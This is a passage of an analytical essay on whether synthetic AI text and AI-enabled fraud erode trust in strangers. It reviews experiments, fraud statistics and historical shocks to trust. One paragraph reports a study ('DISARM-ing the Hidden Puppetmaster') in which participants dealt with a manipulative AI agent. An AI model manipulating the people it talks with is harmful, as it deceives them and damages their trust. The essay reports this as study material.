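The experiment is limited as evidence about writing because ChatGPT made choices but sent no messages. The team also used the version from January 2023. Players received no feedback between games, so they could not learn that trusting the unknown partner had cost them money. Employers on Freelancer.com did get feedback, and within months they gave less weight to tailored proposals.

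### The incentive to keep quiet

When readers punish disclosed AI use and overlook hidden use, senders have a good reason to hide it. In the flat example, an owner who admits a chatbot wrote the reply gets 4 out of 10, while one who says nothing gets close to 8.

Exposure is the main risk. Suppose a reader who catches the owner hiding AI use gives only 2, since Schilke and Reimann found exposure by others worse than admission. If the chance of exposure is *q*, hiding gives an average of

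8 × (1 − *q*) + 2 × *q* = 8 − 6*q*,

which is better than 4 as long as *q* is below two-thirds. Few owners face anything like that risk today, although a tenant with a current chatbot can check a long message far more reliably than before.

In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, players delegated almost as many decisions to AI when their partner would know (38%) as when the partner would not (41%). Perhaps they underestimated the penalty for using AI, or liked not having to make the decision and write a justification for it. Either way, many people will use AI even when the rules reveal it. Outside an experiment, senders can stay silent unless a law requires disclosure, so readers seldom get the information that triggers the penalty.

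### Whether suspicion is growing outside the laboratory

Some groups of readers have become suspicious. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers now routinely look for AI and that some see it in work that students wrote themselves. He also mentioned a growing number of lawsuits by students whose colleges failed or expelled them on suspicion of using AI. In *LLM or Human?*, machine-learning experts who weren't told who wrote a research summary shifted from judging its scientific merit to looking for robotic phrasing and words like "delve". *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines suspicions that customers raise in Amazon reviews without being prompted by a label. Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI grew more suspicious over time.

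These readers have reasons to care who wrote a text that most people lack. Teachers have to grade the writer, book buyers have paid for an author's work, and the forum's members came to look for fakes. Their reactions don't show how someone reads a message from a landlord or a neighbour.

Evidence about ordinary readers in 2026 suggests the opposite. In June, British readers sent slightly more money to AI-assisted writers when nobody mentioned AI. In a test by Joos and colleagues, LinkedIn readers who were unsure assumed the author was human. Wu and colleagues found that AI writing on LinkedIn was associated with greater engagement, even though AI text is more common there than on most platforms. Engagement doesn't measure trust directly, and people who write with AI may differ from others in ways that attract readers. But if LinkedIn users widely recognized and resented AI text, it would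 probably be associated with less engagement.

It is harder to say whether suspicion among ordinary readers has grown, because few researchers have asked the same question twice. Zhu and Molnar came closest, with two samples seven months apart. They found no increase, but samples of that size could miss a substantial one. Judging by the confidence interval in the first experiment, the implied probability of AI among readers who heard nothing has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A change between two such samples would have to exceed roughly 12 points to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a rise from 0% to 8%. The second sample is also well over a year old.

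Molnar's team is now testing what makes people suspicious, including high stakes and having been harmed by AI use. Either could affect the flat hunter, who has a month's rent at stake and may be more suspicious of the next reply if they have already lost a deposit to a swindler using a chatbot. If bad experiences are the trigger, suspicion could stay low for years and then rise quickly as fraud reaches more people. A survey of people's general familiarity with AI would not predict that rise.

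### Opinions of one sender

In nearly all these experiments, readers rate Alex, John or the managing director. None of those ratings measures generalized trust, because a reader could give Alex the same low score for thinking "Alex is lazy" as for thinking "nobody means what they write any more".

Readers might come to think better of people who write without AI. Nakano and colleagues told some participants that AI had contributed 0% of a text, and several raised their opinion of the author. If readers start to admire people who write for themselves, that could offset their lower opinion of AI users, and their average opinion of strangers needn't fall.

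In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, players who knew whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding were more guarded with ChatGPT and went on trusting people. But every version of the experiment involved ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show how much players would have trusted people without AI involved.

Hardin's account gives a rough idea of how much the disclosure penalty could matter if it spread. Under the updating rule, a person's estimate of how trustworthy strangers are eventually settles at the share of encounters that go well. If readers discovered AI use in 2 of every 100 messages from strangers, and counted each discovery as a bad encounter even when the sender was honest, their estimate would fall by at most 2 points, too little for two polls of 3,000 people to detect reliably. If they discovered it in 20 of every 100, the estimate could fall by 20 points, so how often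 readers discover AI use matters at least as much as the size of the penalty.

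## Whether doubt about messages spreads to people in general

A reader can doubt one message, everything on a website, or everyone they have never met, and only the last is a loss of generalized trust. The spread of doubt from messages to people is the least tested step in the erosion argument. Experiments show doubt spreading from fake news to real news, and from one manipulative chatbot to AI in general. But no study since 2025 appears to have measured participants' generalized trust after exposing them to AI-generated text or bots. Indirect evidence suggests that adults' generalized trust rarely changes for long, and that losing money to a fraudster lowers it more than suspecting a chatbot does.

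### Who gets the blame

Hardin's account of trust as a summary of experience also works as a simple Bayesian model, in which people count good and bad encounters. Suppose someone's belief about strangers rests on the equivalent of 60 good encounters and 40 bad ones. Then

expected decency = good encounters / all encounters = 60 / 100 = 60%.

This person now meets ten more deceptions, all in online messages. If they blame people in general, their expectation of people falls to 60/110, or about 55%. If they blame online messages, their expectation of people stays at 60% and only their expectation of messages falls. For example, if their separate count for messages was 12 good and 8 bad, also 60%, it drops to 12/30, or 40%. They will now ignore most advertisements for flats but may still lend their phone to a stranger in the street. If they instead divide the blame equally between people and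 messages, their expectation of people falls to 60/105, or about 57%.

The effect also depends on how much experience the person already has. Someone who has had 600 good encounters and 400 bad ones expects 60% of encounters to go well, and this falls only to 59.4% if they attribute ten deceptions to people in general. For someone with 6 good encounters and 4 bad ones, the same ten deceptions lower it from 60% to 30%. The adults Uslaner describes resemble the first person, while a teenager who has dealt with few strangers might be closer to the second.

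Deception lowers a person's trust in strangers only if it is more common than they expected. If 60 of someone's first 100 encounters with strangers were good, and they then meet 15 honest strangers and 10 deceptive ones, 75 of their 125 encounters have been good, which is still 60%.

AI makes this counting harder because one swindler with a chatbot can send all ten messages. An accurate count of people would then add one dishonest person rather than ten, and the expectation would fall only to 60/101, or 59.4%. The flat hunter can't see how many people are behind ten fraudulent listings, so automated fraud could make strangers seem more dishonest than they are.

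### When people can't tell bots from humans

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the best direct test of attribution. Its 975 participants played a version of the trust game in groups of 15. Each round, a player called a selector received 10 points, asked two candidates one question and read their replies. The selector could keep the points or give them to one candidate, who received triple the amount and decided how much to return. Pairings changed every round, so selectors could learn about the candidates as a population but not build a relationship with any of them.

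In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots run by GPT-4o. The bots were more generous than the humans, returning 19.1 points on average compared with 11.4. They were also easy to spot in principle, because their messages were more than twice as long. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one.

Selectors in the first study, who didn't know which candidates were bots, missed this pattern. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, and chose the two about equally often. Jiang and colleagues fitted a learning model to these expectations and concluded that selectors were blaming bots for disappointing results that came from humans, and crediting humans with the bots' generosity.

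The evidence that selectors underestimated the bots (by 5.4 points) is stronger than the evidence that they overestimated the humans (by only 1.4). Selectors expected 12.8 points from humans whether or not their groups included bots, so meeting generous bots did not visibly raise their expectations of people.

In the second study, all participants knew that some candidates might be bots, but only half of the groups saw icons showing which ones were. Selectors who saw the icons formed separate beliefs about bots and humans. They avoided bots at first, then came to prefer them. The icons let selectors attribute each outcome to the right category, as the separate count does in the Bayesian model.

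The third study ran for 18 rounds instead of 10. Without icons, selectors increasingly kept their points rather than invest in anyone, which is the kind of withdrawal that worried Hardin. Selectors whose expectations were less accurate were more likely to keep their points.

If the bots had been dishonest, the same confusion should have led players to blame humans for it. Jiang and colleagues didn't test that, and they measured what players expected of candidates in the game, not what they thought of most people. A follow-up could use dishonest bots, then have the selectors play with new partners they know are human. If these selectors trusted their new partners less than selectors who had never played with a bot, doubt would have spread from an online channel to people.

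Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, came closer to such a test and found no spillover. They put 236 people into groups of three humans and one bot, and labelled the bot as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players chose how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot, which grew by half before being split equally. Some bots always contributed everything, some matched the group's average, and some contributed nothing. Each participant then played a single prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group.

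Neither the bot's label nor its behaviour made a detectable difference to cooperation in that final game. Even players who had spent ten rounds with a free-rider they believed to be human did not become noticeably less cooperative. But they had seen only the group's total contributions, so they may not have realized that one member was giving nothing. The final partner also came from the same group. With about 40 people for each combination of label and behaviour, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

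Outside the laboratory, suspicion of bots might even protect generalized trust, because a reader who dismisses an abusive stranger as a bot, mistakenly or not, has no new reason to distrust people. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) describes the accusation "you're a bot" as common in online arguments, and notes that there is little evidence about what prompts such suspicion.

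### Doubt about news and about AI

Other experiments have measured spillover from one kind of message to another. In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues surveyed 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce a fake news story about a court convicting Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another watched the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A third group saw no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated, had really happened.

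The fake-news video raised the odds of calling an item false by 16%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. It increased disbelief in genuine news about as much as in fake news, so participants did not get better at telling them apart. The art video had a slightly smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two videos' effects was not significant either.

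In the Bayesian model's terms, the viewers attributed the possibility of fakery to online news as a whole. Tulin and colleagues did not ask whether the viewers also thought worse of the people around them. Knowing about AI does not necessarily make people more sceptical. Participants who had never heard of generative AI were more likely than the others to call news false.

A much larger experiment also found a small loss of trust in news, but readers responded to it by using a reliable newspaper more. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, whose readers took one of two online quizzes. In one, they tried to pick out the AI-generated image in each of three pairs, and in the other, they guessed the countries where similar pictures were taken. According to their July 2026 update, 17,199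 people took part, and those looking for AI images got only 28% of answers right.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news by 0.1. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 out of 3. Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but good newspapers can partly protect themselves and so become more valuable relative to the rest.

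The treatment concerned images rather than text, and the outcome was trust in institutions. Nearly all the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, so they had a trusted source to turn to. Someone looking for a flat who doubts online advertisements could similarly turn to a letting agency. That would change how they deal with strangers, but not necessarily what they think of them. Concern about misinformation may also fade. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no lasting effect on it.

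People who meet a dishonest AI seem to blame AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants interacted with a manipulative AI agent, and some of them saw an interface that exposed its tactics. The interface greatly reduced their belief that the agent had good intentions. By the end of the study, after the researchers had explained the manipulation, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups. The published results cover attitudes to the agent and to AI, so they don't show whether participants also trusted people less.

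Lower trust in AI need not mean lower trust in people. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) found that 1,491 Americans trusted advances in AI less than other scientific advances, especially when the advances concerned dating. It also cites work by Christian Montag and colleagues, who found only a small to moderate overlap between people's trust in humans and their trust in AI.

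The trust games that Röttger and colleagues and Dvorak and colleagues ran don't show whether synthetic text lowers trust in most people either, because they measured trust in one particular writer or partner. Anyone who claims that it has done so, or will, is extrapolating from research on other questions.

### How far adults' trust moves

Whom adults blame matters much only if their trust can change. Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, show that it does change but usually recovers. *How persistent is generalised trust?* (Dawson, 2019) used a long-running British survey and found that people's trust tends to return to its earlier level after rising or falling. Dawson concludes that the years before adulthood matter most for trust.

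Another panel study, *Re-evaluating the individual level causes of trust*, followed people over six years and suggests that life events affect trust less than they seem to. Life events appeared to have substantial effects on later trust when the study compared different people, but only two of the factors it examined still predicted a change when it compared each person with their own earlier answers. This is probably because people who go through certain events already differed in trust before those events.

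These findings favour Uslaner's view that trust is a stable disposition, though probably less strongly than they appear to. Some of the apparent recovery is noise, because someone who happens to give an unusually low answer one year will tend to give a higher one the next, even if their attitude hasn't changed. Both studies also cover ordinary life before chatbots, so they can't rule out a larger response to an unusual change in what strangers send one another.

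Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to differences in trust. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so if identical twins are more alike in their trust, genes probably play a part. Kettlewell and Tymula (2021), in *The Heritability of Trust and Trustworthiness Depends on the Measure of Trust*, studied 1,120 Australian twins. On a survey question about trust, the correlation was 0.32 between identical twins and 0.04 between fraternal twins. They estimate that genes account for 29% of the differences between people, and that influences twins don't share, together with errors in measuring trust, account for the other 71%.

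Other estimates of how much genes contribute to differences in trust range from 3% to 66% in the studies that Kettlewell and Tymula reviewed. UTS's *Unravelling the genetic and environmental influences on trust* gives about 33%, based on Australian twins and a meta-analysis. Kettlewell and Tymula found no clear role for genes in trust game decisions.

If parents taught their children how far to trust strangers, as Uslaner holds, trust should correlate more strongly between fraternal twins raised together than the 0.04 found in the survey. That weak correlation leaves much room for individual experience, as Hardin would expect. But *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not* reports an experiment with female twins in which shared upbringing did help explain distrust. The experiment measured distrust by how much of another player's money participants chose to take, which could reflect greed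 as much as suspicion.

High heritability would not prevent a general decline in trust, because heritability describes why people differ from one another, not whether their average can change. Height is highly heritable, yet average height rose in many countries during the twentieth century as nutrition improved.

A tendency to recover doesn't rule out a lasting decline either, if the cause persists. Suppose each year's deceptions lower a person's trust by 2 points, and half of any earlier loss fades within a year. The total loss is then

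this year's loss = half of last year's loss + 2.

The loss of trust grows from 2 points to 3, then 3.5, and settles at 4. Trust stays 4 points lower for as long as the deceptions continue at the same rate, and recovers if they stop. Panel studies of single events would correctly show that each loss is temporary but miss the cumulative effect of repeated deceptions.

Young people may respond more strongly. *Trust in Time*, a dissertation from Lund University, notes that most research on how trust develops uses data from adults, and surprisingly little examines adolescence. If trust forms mainly during adolescence, people who were 14 when ChatGPT appeared are a better group to study than their parents. They turned 18 around 2026, so surveys of adults have only just begun to include them.

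### Fraud and its victims

Fraud could lower trust in people more directly than suspicion of AI does, because victims know that somebody took their money. They might also blame online messages, but it is hard to blame only the software. Victims also remember a definite loss rather than just a suspicion.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the bureau's first annual report on internet crime to count AI-related cases separately. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), it listed 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts all internet crime at 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% in a year. AI-related cases therefore made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all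 complaints.

These figures probably understate the use of AI. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and most readers can't recognize synthetic text. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said its numbers might be too low. The FBI confirmed AI use in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. But the AI category also covers cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos, so not all of these cases involved synthetic text. The figures also don't show how many of the frauds would have happened without AI.

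Many more people experience fraud of some kind than file complaints. In August 2025, the British consumer organization Which? surveyed over 8,000 adults for *The ripples of fraud*, and 14% had experienced a scam in the previous year. Which? warns that defensive behaviour online could affect how digital markets work if it persists.

*Trust No More?*, the most relevant study of victims, used the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that followed the same people from 2012 to 2020. It found that fraud significantly reduced victims' generalized trust for up to two years, after which their trust tended to recover. This is direct evidence that a particular deception can make people trust strangers in general less. It also fits Dawson's finding that changes in adult trust are temporary. But the data predate chatbots. The study controlled for demographic and economic differences, but victims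 may have differed from other people in ways it didn't measure.

Research on crime more broadly has found weaker effects. *When does criminal victimization undermine generalized trust?* (2024), a study using two German panels, describes the average effects in earlier longitudinal research as small. It suggests that particular crimes, or repeated ones, might do more harm. Fraud could plausibly be one of those crimes because, unlike burglary, it exploits the victim's trust.

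People also seem to mind a loss more when someone has cheated them. Popular Science's *The sucker's dilemma* describes an experiment in which participants invested less in a company when the risk of loss came from fraud than when the same risk came from market forces. One fraud might therefore count as several bad encounters in the Bayesian model. People who only hear about a fraud can react too. For example, investors near Bernie Madoff's victims withdrew money from their advisers.

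By a rough calculation, if AI raised the yearly rate of fraud victimization by half, the share of adults who say most people can be trusted could fall by about 1.2 percentage points. This assumes that 14% of adults now fall victim each year, independently of whether they did the year before, and that for two years afterward each victim is 10 percentage points less likely to say most people can be trusted. Raising the yearly rate to 21% would increase the share of adults victimized within the past two years from 26% (1 − 0.86²) to 38% (1 − 0.79²).

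Two polls of 3,000 people would probably miss such a fall. The 10-point effect is an assumption, and the fall would be larger if fraud also lowered trust among victims' friends and relatives. It would be smaller if the same people were defrauded repeatedly, or if victims blamed online messages rather than people in general, as people who get too many robocalls stop answering unknown numbers.

### Why most messages never raise the question

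The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory gives a reason to expect that doubt about everyday synthetic text will spread little to people in general. As Tulin and colleagues summarize it, people passively accept what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. In everyday interactions, they spontaneously consider a statement's truth less than 10% of the time. This habit saves effort and usually works because most of what people hear is true.

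Suppose the flat hunter reads 1,000 messages from strangers, wonders whether 100 of them are honest, and decides that 10 of those are deceptive. Only those 10, or 1% of the messages, would give the flat hunter a reason to trust strangers less. This fits the finding in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* that readers who are told nothing about AI judge a sender as if a person had written the message.

Experiments can easily disturb the truth default, the habit of believing what others say, because asking people to judge whether a statement is accurate may make them suspicious. Tulin and colleagues found that participants were slightly more inclined to call news fake than true, and suggest that warnings about AI may be eroding the truth default. But they asked everyone whether each event had really occurred, which could itself have prompted suspicion. In the group that saw no video, the inclination was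 also too small to distinguish from zero. The study doesn't show whether people doubt everyday messages, such as one from a landlord, when nobody has asked them to check.

Public warnings about AI could trigger doubt outside the laboratory. A tenant who has just read about fake listings may examine the next reply more closely, and Tulin and colleagues' results suggest that honest owners would face this extra scrutiny too. If the doubt fades as quickly as concern seems to have faded in the German experiment, only frequent warnings would sustain it.

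The truth default protects generalized trust from vague suspicion, but it also leaves people exposed to the few messages that are lies. If AI makes fraud more common, more of them will be defrauded, and the Chinese data suggest that victims will trust strangers less for a year or two afterwards.

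## What past shocks did to trust

Fraud seems to lower its victims' trust for a year or two, but some larger shocks appear to have lowered trust for decades or even generations. Those shocks involved betrayal, mass death or a sharp fall in income, and synthetic text doesn't closely resemble any of them. Communication technologies are closer precedents. Television and online social networks seem to have lowered trust in strangers, though probably not by making people doubt who had written to them.

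Places that suffered a shock may have differed from other places beforehand, so simply comparing trust between them can't show what the shock did. Many researchers therefore use an instrument, which is something that changed how hard the shock hit a place but could affect trust in no other way. Mountains that block television signals are one example. If the mountains also affect trust by, say, isolating villages from trade, the estimate will be wrong.

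### Neighbours who sold or reported each other

Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, asked whether Africans trust others less today if their ancestors' ethnic group lost many people to the slave trades, which lasted more than 400 years. At first, most captives came from wars and large raids. Later, people also sold those close to them into slavery, partly because they could exchange captives for guns and iron weapons. In the 1840s, the missionary Sigismund Koelle interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone. Kidnappers had taken just over 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%.

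Nunn and Wantchekon matched records of slaves' ethnic origins to about 20,000 people in a 2005 survey of 17 African countries. They measured each ethnic group's exposure to the slave trade by the number of slaves taken per square kilometre of its land, on a logarithmic scale. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with roughly 0.16 standard deviations less trust in neighbours and 0.10 less in people from other ethnic groups.

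The survey mostly measured particularized trust, meaning trust in relatives, neighbours and members of one's own ethnic group. Trust in other ethnic groups comes closest to generalized trust, and it showed the smallest effect. The slave trades explain only about 1% of the variation between individuals in how much they trust their neighbours.

Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast as the instrument, since traders took fewer people from far inland. If living near the sea reduced trust for some other reason, the same pattern should appear on other continents. They found no significant relationship between trust and distance from the coast in Asia or Europe.

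They also compared the history of each person's ethnic group with that of the place where the person now lives. The two differ for people who have moved or whose families have. Ancestry mattered at least twice as much as location, so most of the effect seems to come from beliefs people carry with them rather than from bad local courts or governments.

East Germany offers a more recent case of betrayal by acquaintances. In the 1980s, about 1% of its population worked as unofficial informers for the secret police, the Stasi. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. Each Stasi district office ran surveillance in its own district, while the central government decided almost everything else, so the counties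 should have differed mainly in how many informers they had. The paper uses the average density of informers in the rest of a county's district as an instrument for the county's own density.

In East Germany, a one-standard-deviation increase in the density of Stasi informers, over a third of the average, lowered trust in strangers after reunification by about 0.1 standard deviations. A simple comparison of all counties, though, shows slightly more trust where there were more informers, possibly because the Stasi sent more of them to places with a livelier civic life. Comparing trust between heavy and light users of chatbots could mislead researchers in the same way.

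Informers in East Germany betrayed people who knew them, yet trust in strangers fell, so doubt can evidently spread from one group of people to another. Suspicion alone may also have caused harm. Lichter and colleagues found that voter turnout was already lower in heavily watched areas in 1990, and infer that life under surveillance lowered it, rather than later revelations about the extent of the spying. Many East Germans would not yet have known which of their friends had informed on them. However, turnout is not a direct measure of trust, and misjudging who was an informer could put someone in prison.

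The damage seems to have faded somewhat. The effects on political interest and engagement, which the researchers could follow from 1990, weakened during the 2000s. The effects on trust and the other outcomes studied were also generally smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

### Influenza and lost income

Shocks can lower trust even if nobody betrays anyone. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 infected about a third of the world's population and killed between 50 and 100 million people. Nobody surveyed trust at the time, so Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, in *Epidemics and Trust*, estimated it from Americans' answers to the General Social Survey between 1978 and 2018. They studied respondents whose ancestors had come from 18 countries, and assumed that parents pass some of their trust on to their children. An American whose family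 left Italy before the pandemic would then have inherited some of the trust Italians had before it, and one whose family left afterwards would have inherited some of the trust they had later.

The survey doesn't record when respondents' ancestors arrived, so the method estimates this from the respondent's year of birth, allowing 25 years per generation. With 1918 as the dividing line, a third-generation American born in 1940 would count as a descendant of people who left before the pandemic, and one born in 1945 as a descendant of people who left after it.

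Aassve and colleagues then compared the change in inherited trust between countries with higher and lower death rates. Each additional death per 1,000 inhabitants lowered trust by 1.4 percentage points. If that is right, some of the damage lasted for most of a century. But this method can only detect damage that families passed on, so it can't show how much faded sooner. The United States also introduced national immigration quotas in the early 1920s, which may have changed who came from each country.

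The damage to trust may have depended on what people heard about the pandemic as well as what happened to them. It was greater for countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War, although their average death rates were similar to those of countries at war. Aassve and colleagues suggest that newspapers in neutral countries, which were free of wartime censorship, gave readers a better idea of how severe the pandemic was. Reports about AI could similarly influence trust among people who rarely encounter synthetic text.

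Russia's 2009 recession is easier to study because researchers have surveys from before and after it. The economy shrank by 8%, but the worst-hit quarter of regions shrank by 20% while the least affected quarter grew by 1%. Ananyev and Guriev (2015), in *Crisis and Trust*, predicted each region's loss from how many of its people had worked in oil and gas, metals or industrial machinery in 1989. Soviet planners had chosen where to put those industries long before the recession. A 10% fall in income lowered the share of people who said most people can be trusted by 5 percentage points.

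Across the country, that share fell from 34% in 2008 to 19% in 2009. At the rate Ananyev and Guriev estimated, an 8% fall in income would explain only 4 of those 15 percentage points. The rest might reflect differences between the two surveys, or a nationwide fear, which a comparison between regions can't detect.

By April 2014 the economy had more than recovered. In regions where trust had fallen moderately, it was 1.5 points above its pre-crisis level. In regions where it had fallen a lot, it was still 10 points below that level. Ananyev and Guriev conclude that large shocks to trust can have long-lasting effects.

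Chance could produce some of this pattern. Suppose true trust stays at 30% in two regions, but the 2008 sample happens to put one at 36% and the other at 27%. If later surveys find 30% in both, the first region will seem to have suffered a large, lasting loss of trust and the second no loss. The estimate of how income affected trust doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't sort regions by how far their measured trust fell.

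### The Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran an investment fraud worth billions of dollars that collapsed in December 2008. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) used the court's list of victims, which had 10,276 different names after cleaning, to find where the victims lived. It then compared investors' behaviour before and after the collapse in areas with many victims and areas with few.

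Advisers whose clients lived in areas with one standard deviation more victims of Madoff's fraud per person lost an extra 4.9% of the money they managed. Bank branches in postal areas with more victims gained about 4% in deposits. Victims' own losses accounted for less than 5% of the estimated $363 billion withdrawn from advisers, so most of it probably came from people Madoff had never cheated. The money had not returned within four years.

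The financial crisis happened at the same time and could have hit the same wealthy areas. Gurun and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for local house prices and comparing areas with similar wealth, ages and religious make-up.

Many of Madoff's victims were Jewish, and withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations, which suggests that doubt spread through social ties. The increase in bank deposits faded within about ten miles of a branch. But the doubt stayed fairly narrow. Clients withdrew the most money from advisers who resembled Madoff, and less from those who also helped with financial planning. Investors moved at least a quarter of what they withdrew into banks, where employees they had never met would look after it.

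In survey data, confidence in the criminal justice system, a form of institutional trust, fell more among people more exposed to the fraud. The study's results show that doubt about a type of business can last for years and spread well beyond the victims. But the study didn't measure trust in most people, so it isn't evidence that those investors trusted their neighbours any less.

### Television and radio

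The political scientist Robert Putnam blamed television for part of the decline in American social life. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital* (Olken, 2009) tested whether television has that effect in more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Mountains block the television signal in some villages more than others, so otherwise similar villages can receive different numbers of channels. With each extra channel, villagers spent about 7 more minutes a day watching television and 7 more listening to the radio. The same mountains affect radio signals, so the study can't separate the effects of television and radio.

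The survey, from 2003 and 2004, asked villagers whether various groups could be trusted or whether one had to be careful with them:

| Trust in | Average share who trust | Change per extra channel |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | 25% | −3.6 points |
| People in one's neighbourhood | 71% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| People in one's village | 52% | −5.3 points |
| The village head | 71% | −4.0 points |
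| The village parliament | 69% | −5.3 points |
| The national government | 55% | −3.6 points |
| The president | 53% | −3.3 points |

The 3.6-point fall in trust in people in general is about a seventh of the average. This is a large effect for 14 minutes a day, and it can't be the same for every channel. Villagers received about five channels on average, so a constant effect would mean that television and radio had lowered trust by 18 points, from 43% to 25%, which is hard to believe. The survey question also contrasts trust with being careful, so some of the change could be greater caution.

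Television and radio may have lowered trust by keeping people at home. Each extra channel was associated with about 7% fewer social groups in a village and 11% lower attendance at their meetings. Villagers didn't make up for this by visiting friends more. Olken thinks lost time doesn't explain the whole effect, since attitudes changed too. But the study doesn't show which programmes might have changed them.

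Private television had been spreading for about ten years by the time of the survey, and people were still watching it. The study therefore measures the effect of continuing exposure and can't show whether trust would recover if people stopped watching. Olken also compared places before and after private channels arrived, but only for participation in groups, so the evidence on trust comes from comparing villages at one time.

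Lower trust did not noticeably damage village affairs. All the villages were building roads with public money. Attendance at meetings about the roads was about 3% lower for each extra channel a village received, but just as many people spoke. Engineers who estimated what each road had cost found no more theft in villages with more channels. The last step in the erosion argument, that lower trust reduces cooperation, evidently does not always hold.

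Television may have lowered trust by reducing contact between people, and synthetic text would lower trust in the same way only if it also reduced contact. A flat owner who lets a chatbot answer enquiries still has to show the flat and hand over the keys. Someone who used to exchange long messages with strangers on a forum and now gets only generated replies has lost more contact.

### Broadband and online social networks

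The internet resembles synthetic text more closely because it changed how strangers communicate. Early research found little sign of harm. Uslaner analysed American surveys from 1998 and 2000 and found no significant link between internet use and distrust. But Facebook and Twitter didn't exist yet, and people mainly used the internet alone, much as they would read a newspaper.

*Online social networks and trust* (Sabatini and Sarracino, 2015) used Italian surveys from 2010 and 2011 with about 50,000 people. Trusting people may be more likely to join social networks, so the paper used local broadband availability a few years earlier as an instrument. Broadband availability depended on the old telephone network, which in turn depended on Italy's terrain.

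One study found that using online social networks lowered trust on every measure. Users were less likely to say that most people can be trusted, and thought it less likely that a stranger, a neighbour or the police would return a lost wallet. If the effect is real, it is the closest precedent for the spillover that the erosion argument depends on, because an online activity lowered users' trust in people they met offline.

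Broadband is a less convincing instrument than the mountains in Olken's study, because it also gives people faster access to news, games and shopping, any of which could have lowered trust. The survey recorded only whether someone used a social network, not which one or what they did there. It also covered just two years, too short to show whether users' trust later recovered.

A related paper, *E-participation*, suggests that online interaction lowers trust because users encounter so much hate speech. If so, people lost trust because of abuse that strangers really wrote, which was good evidence about some of those strangers. Most synthetic text is polite, and in the British experiment on political paragraphs, AI made writers seem somewhat friendlier. Widespread AI writing could therefore make strangers online seem nicer than they are. Automated accounts that post abuse would make strangers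 seem worse, especially if readers took the accounts for people.

Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022) later studied how broadband affected civic life in Britain. Connection speed falls quickly with the length of the telephone line to the local exchange, so otherwise similar homes get faster or slower internet. The study combined these differences in speed with surveys from 1997 to 2017 and found that fast internet caused a significant decline in civic and political engagement. People can stop going to political party meetings without trusting strangers less, so this is only indirect evidence about trust.

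Other studies of broadband, which Sabatini and Sarracino review, disagree about the direction of the effect. In Germany, Bauernschuster and colleagues found that people with broadband at home visited friends more often. One study of German towns found that broadband lowered voter turnout, and another found that it raised turnout. Filippo Campante and colleagues found that broadband in Italy reduced turnout in national elections up to 2008, but that this effect had largely reversed by the 2013 election. They attribute the change to how politicians responded to the new medium. A technology's early effect may therefore be a poor guide to its later effect, even if people keep using it.

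### Spam and robocalls

Junk email and automated phone calls are in some ways the closest precedents. In both cases, contacting a stranger became almost free, unwanted messages multiplied, and recipients couldn't easily tell them from the ones they wanted. Email providers responded by filtering out most of the spam, and many people stopped answering calls from unknown numbers.

This has real costs. A hospital that calls a patient from an unfamiliar number may not get through, and neither may an honest landlord.

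But ignoring a call from an unknown number isn't evidence of lower trust in people, because the person may just be avoiding a recorded sales pitch. None of the studies of television and broadband separates unwanted messages from everything else people do with the medium, so they neither support nor rule out the guess that spam or robocalls lowered generalized trust.

Researchers could use reassigned phone numbers to test whether distrust of callers spreads to strangers in general. Phone companies give abandoned numbers to new customers, and some of those numbers are on many more call lists than others. If the companies assign them without regard to who the customer is, people whose numbers are on the most lists should have trusted strangers as much as other customers did before they got their numbers. Lower generalized trust among them afterward would show that distrust had spread beyond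 the phone.

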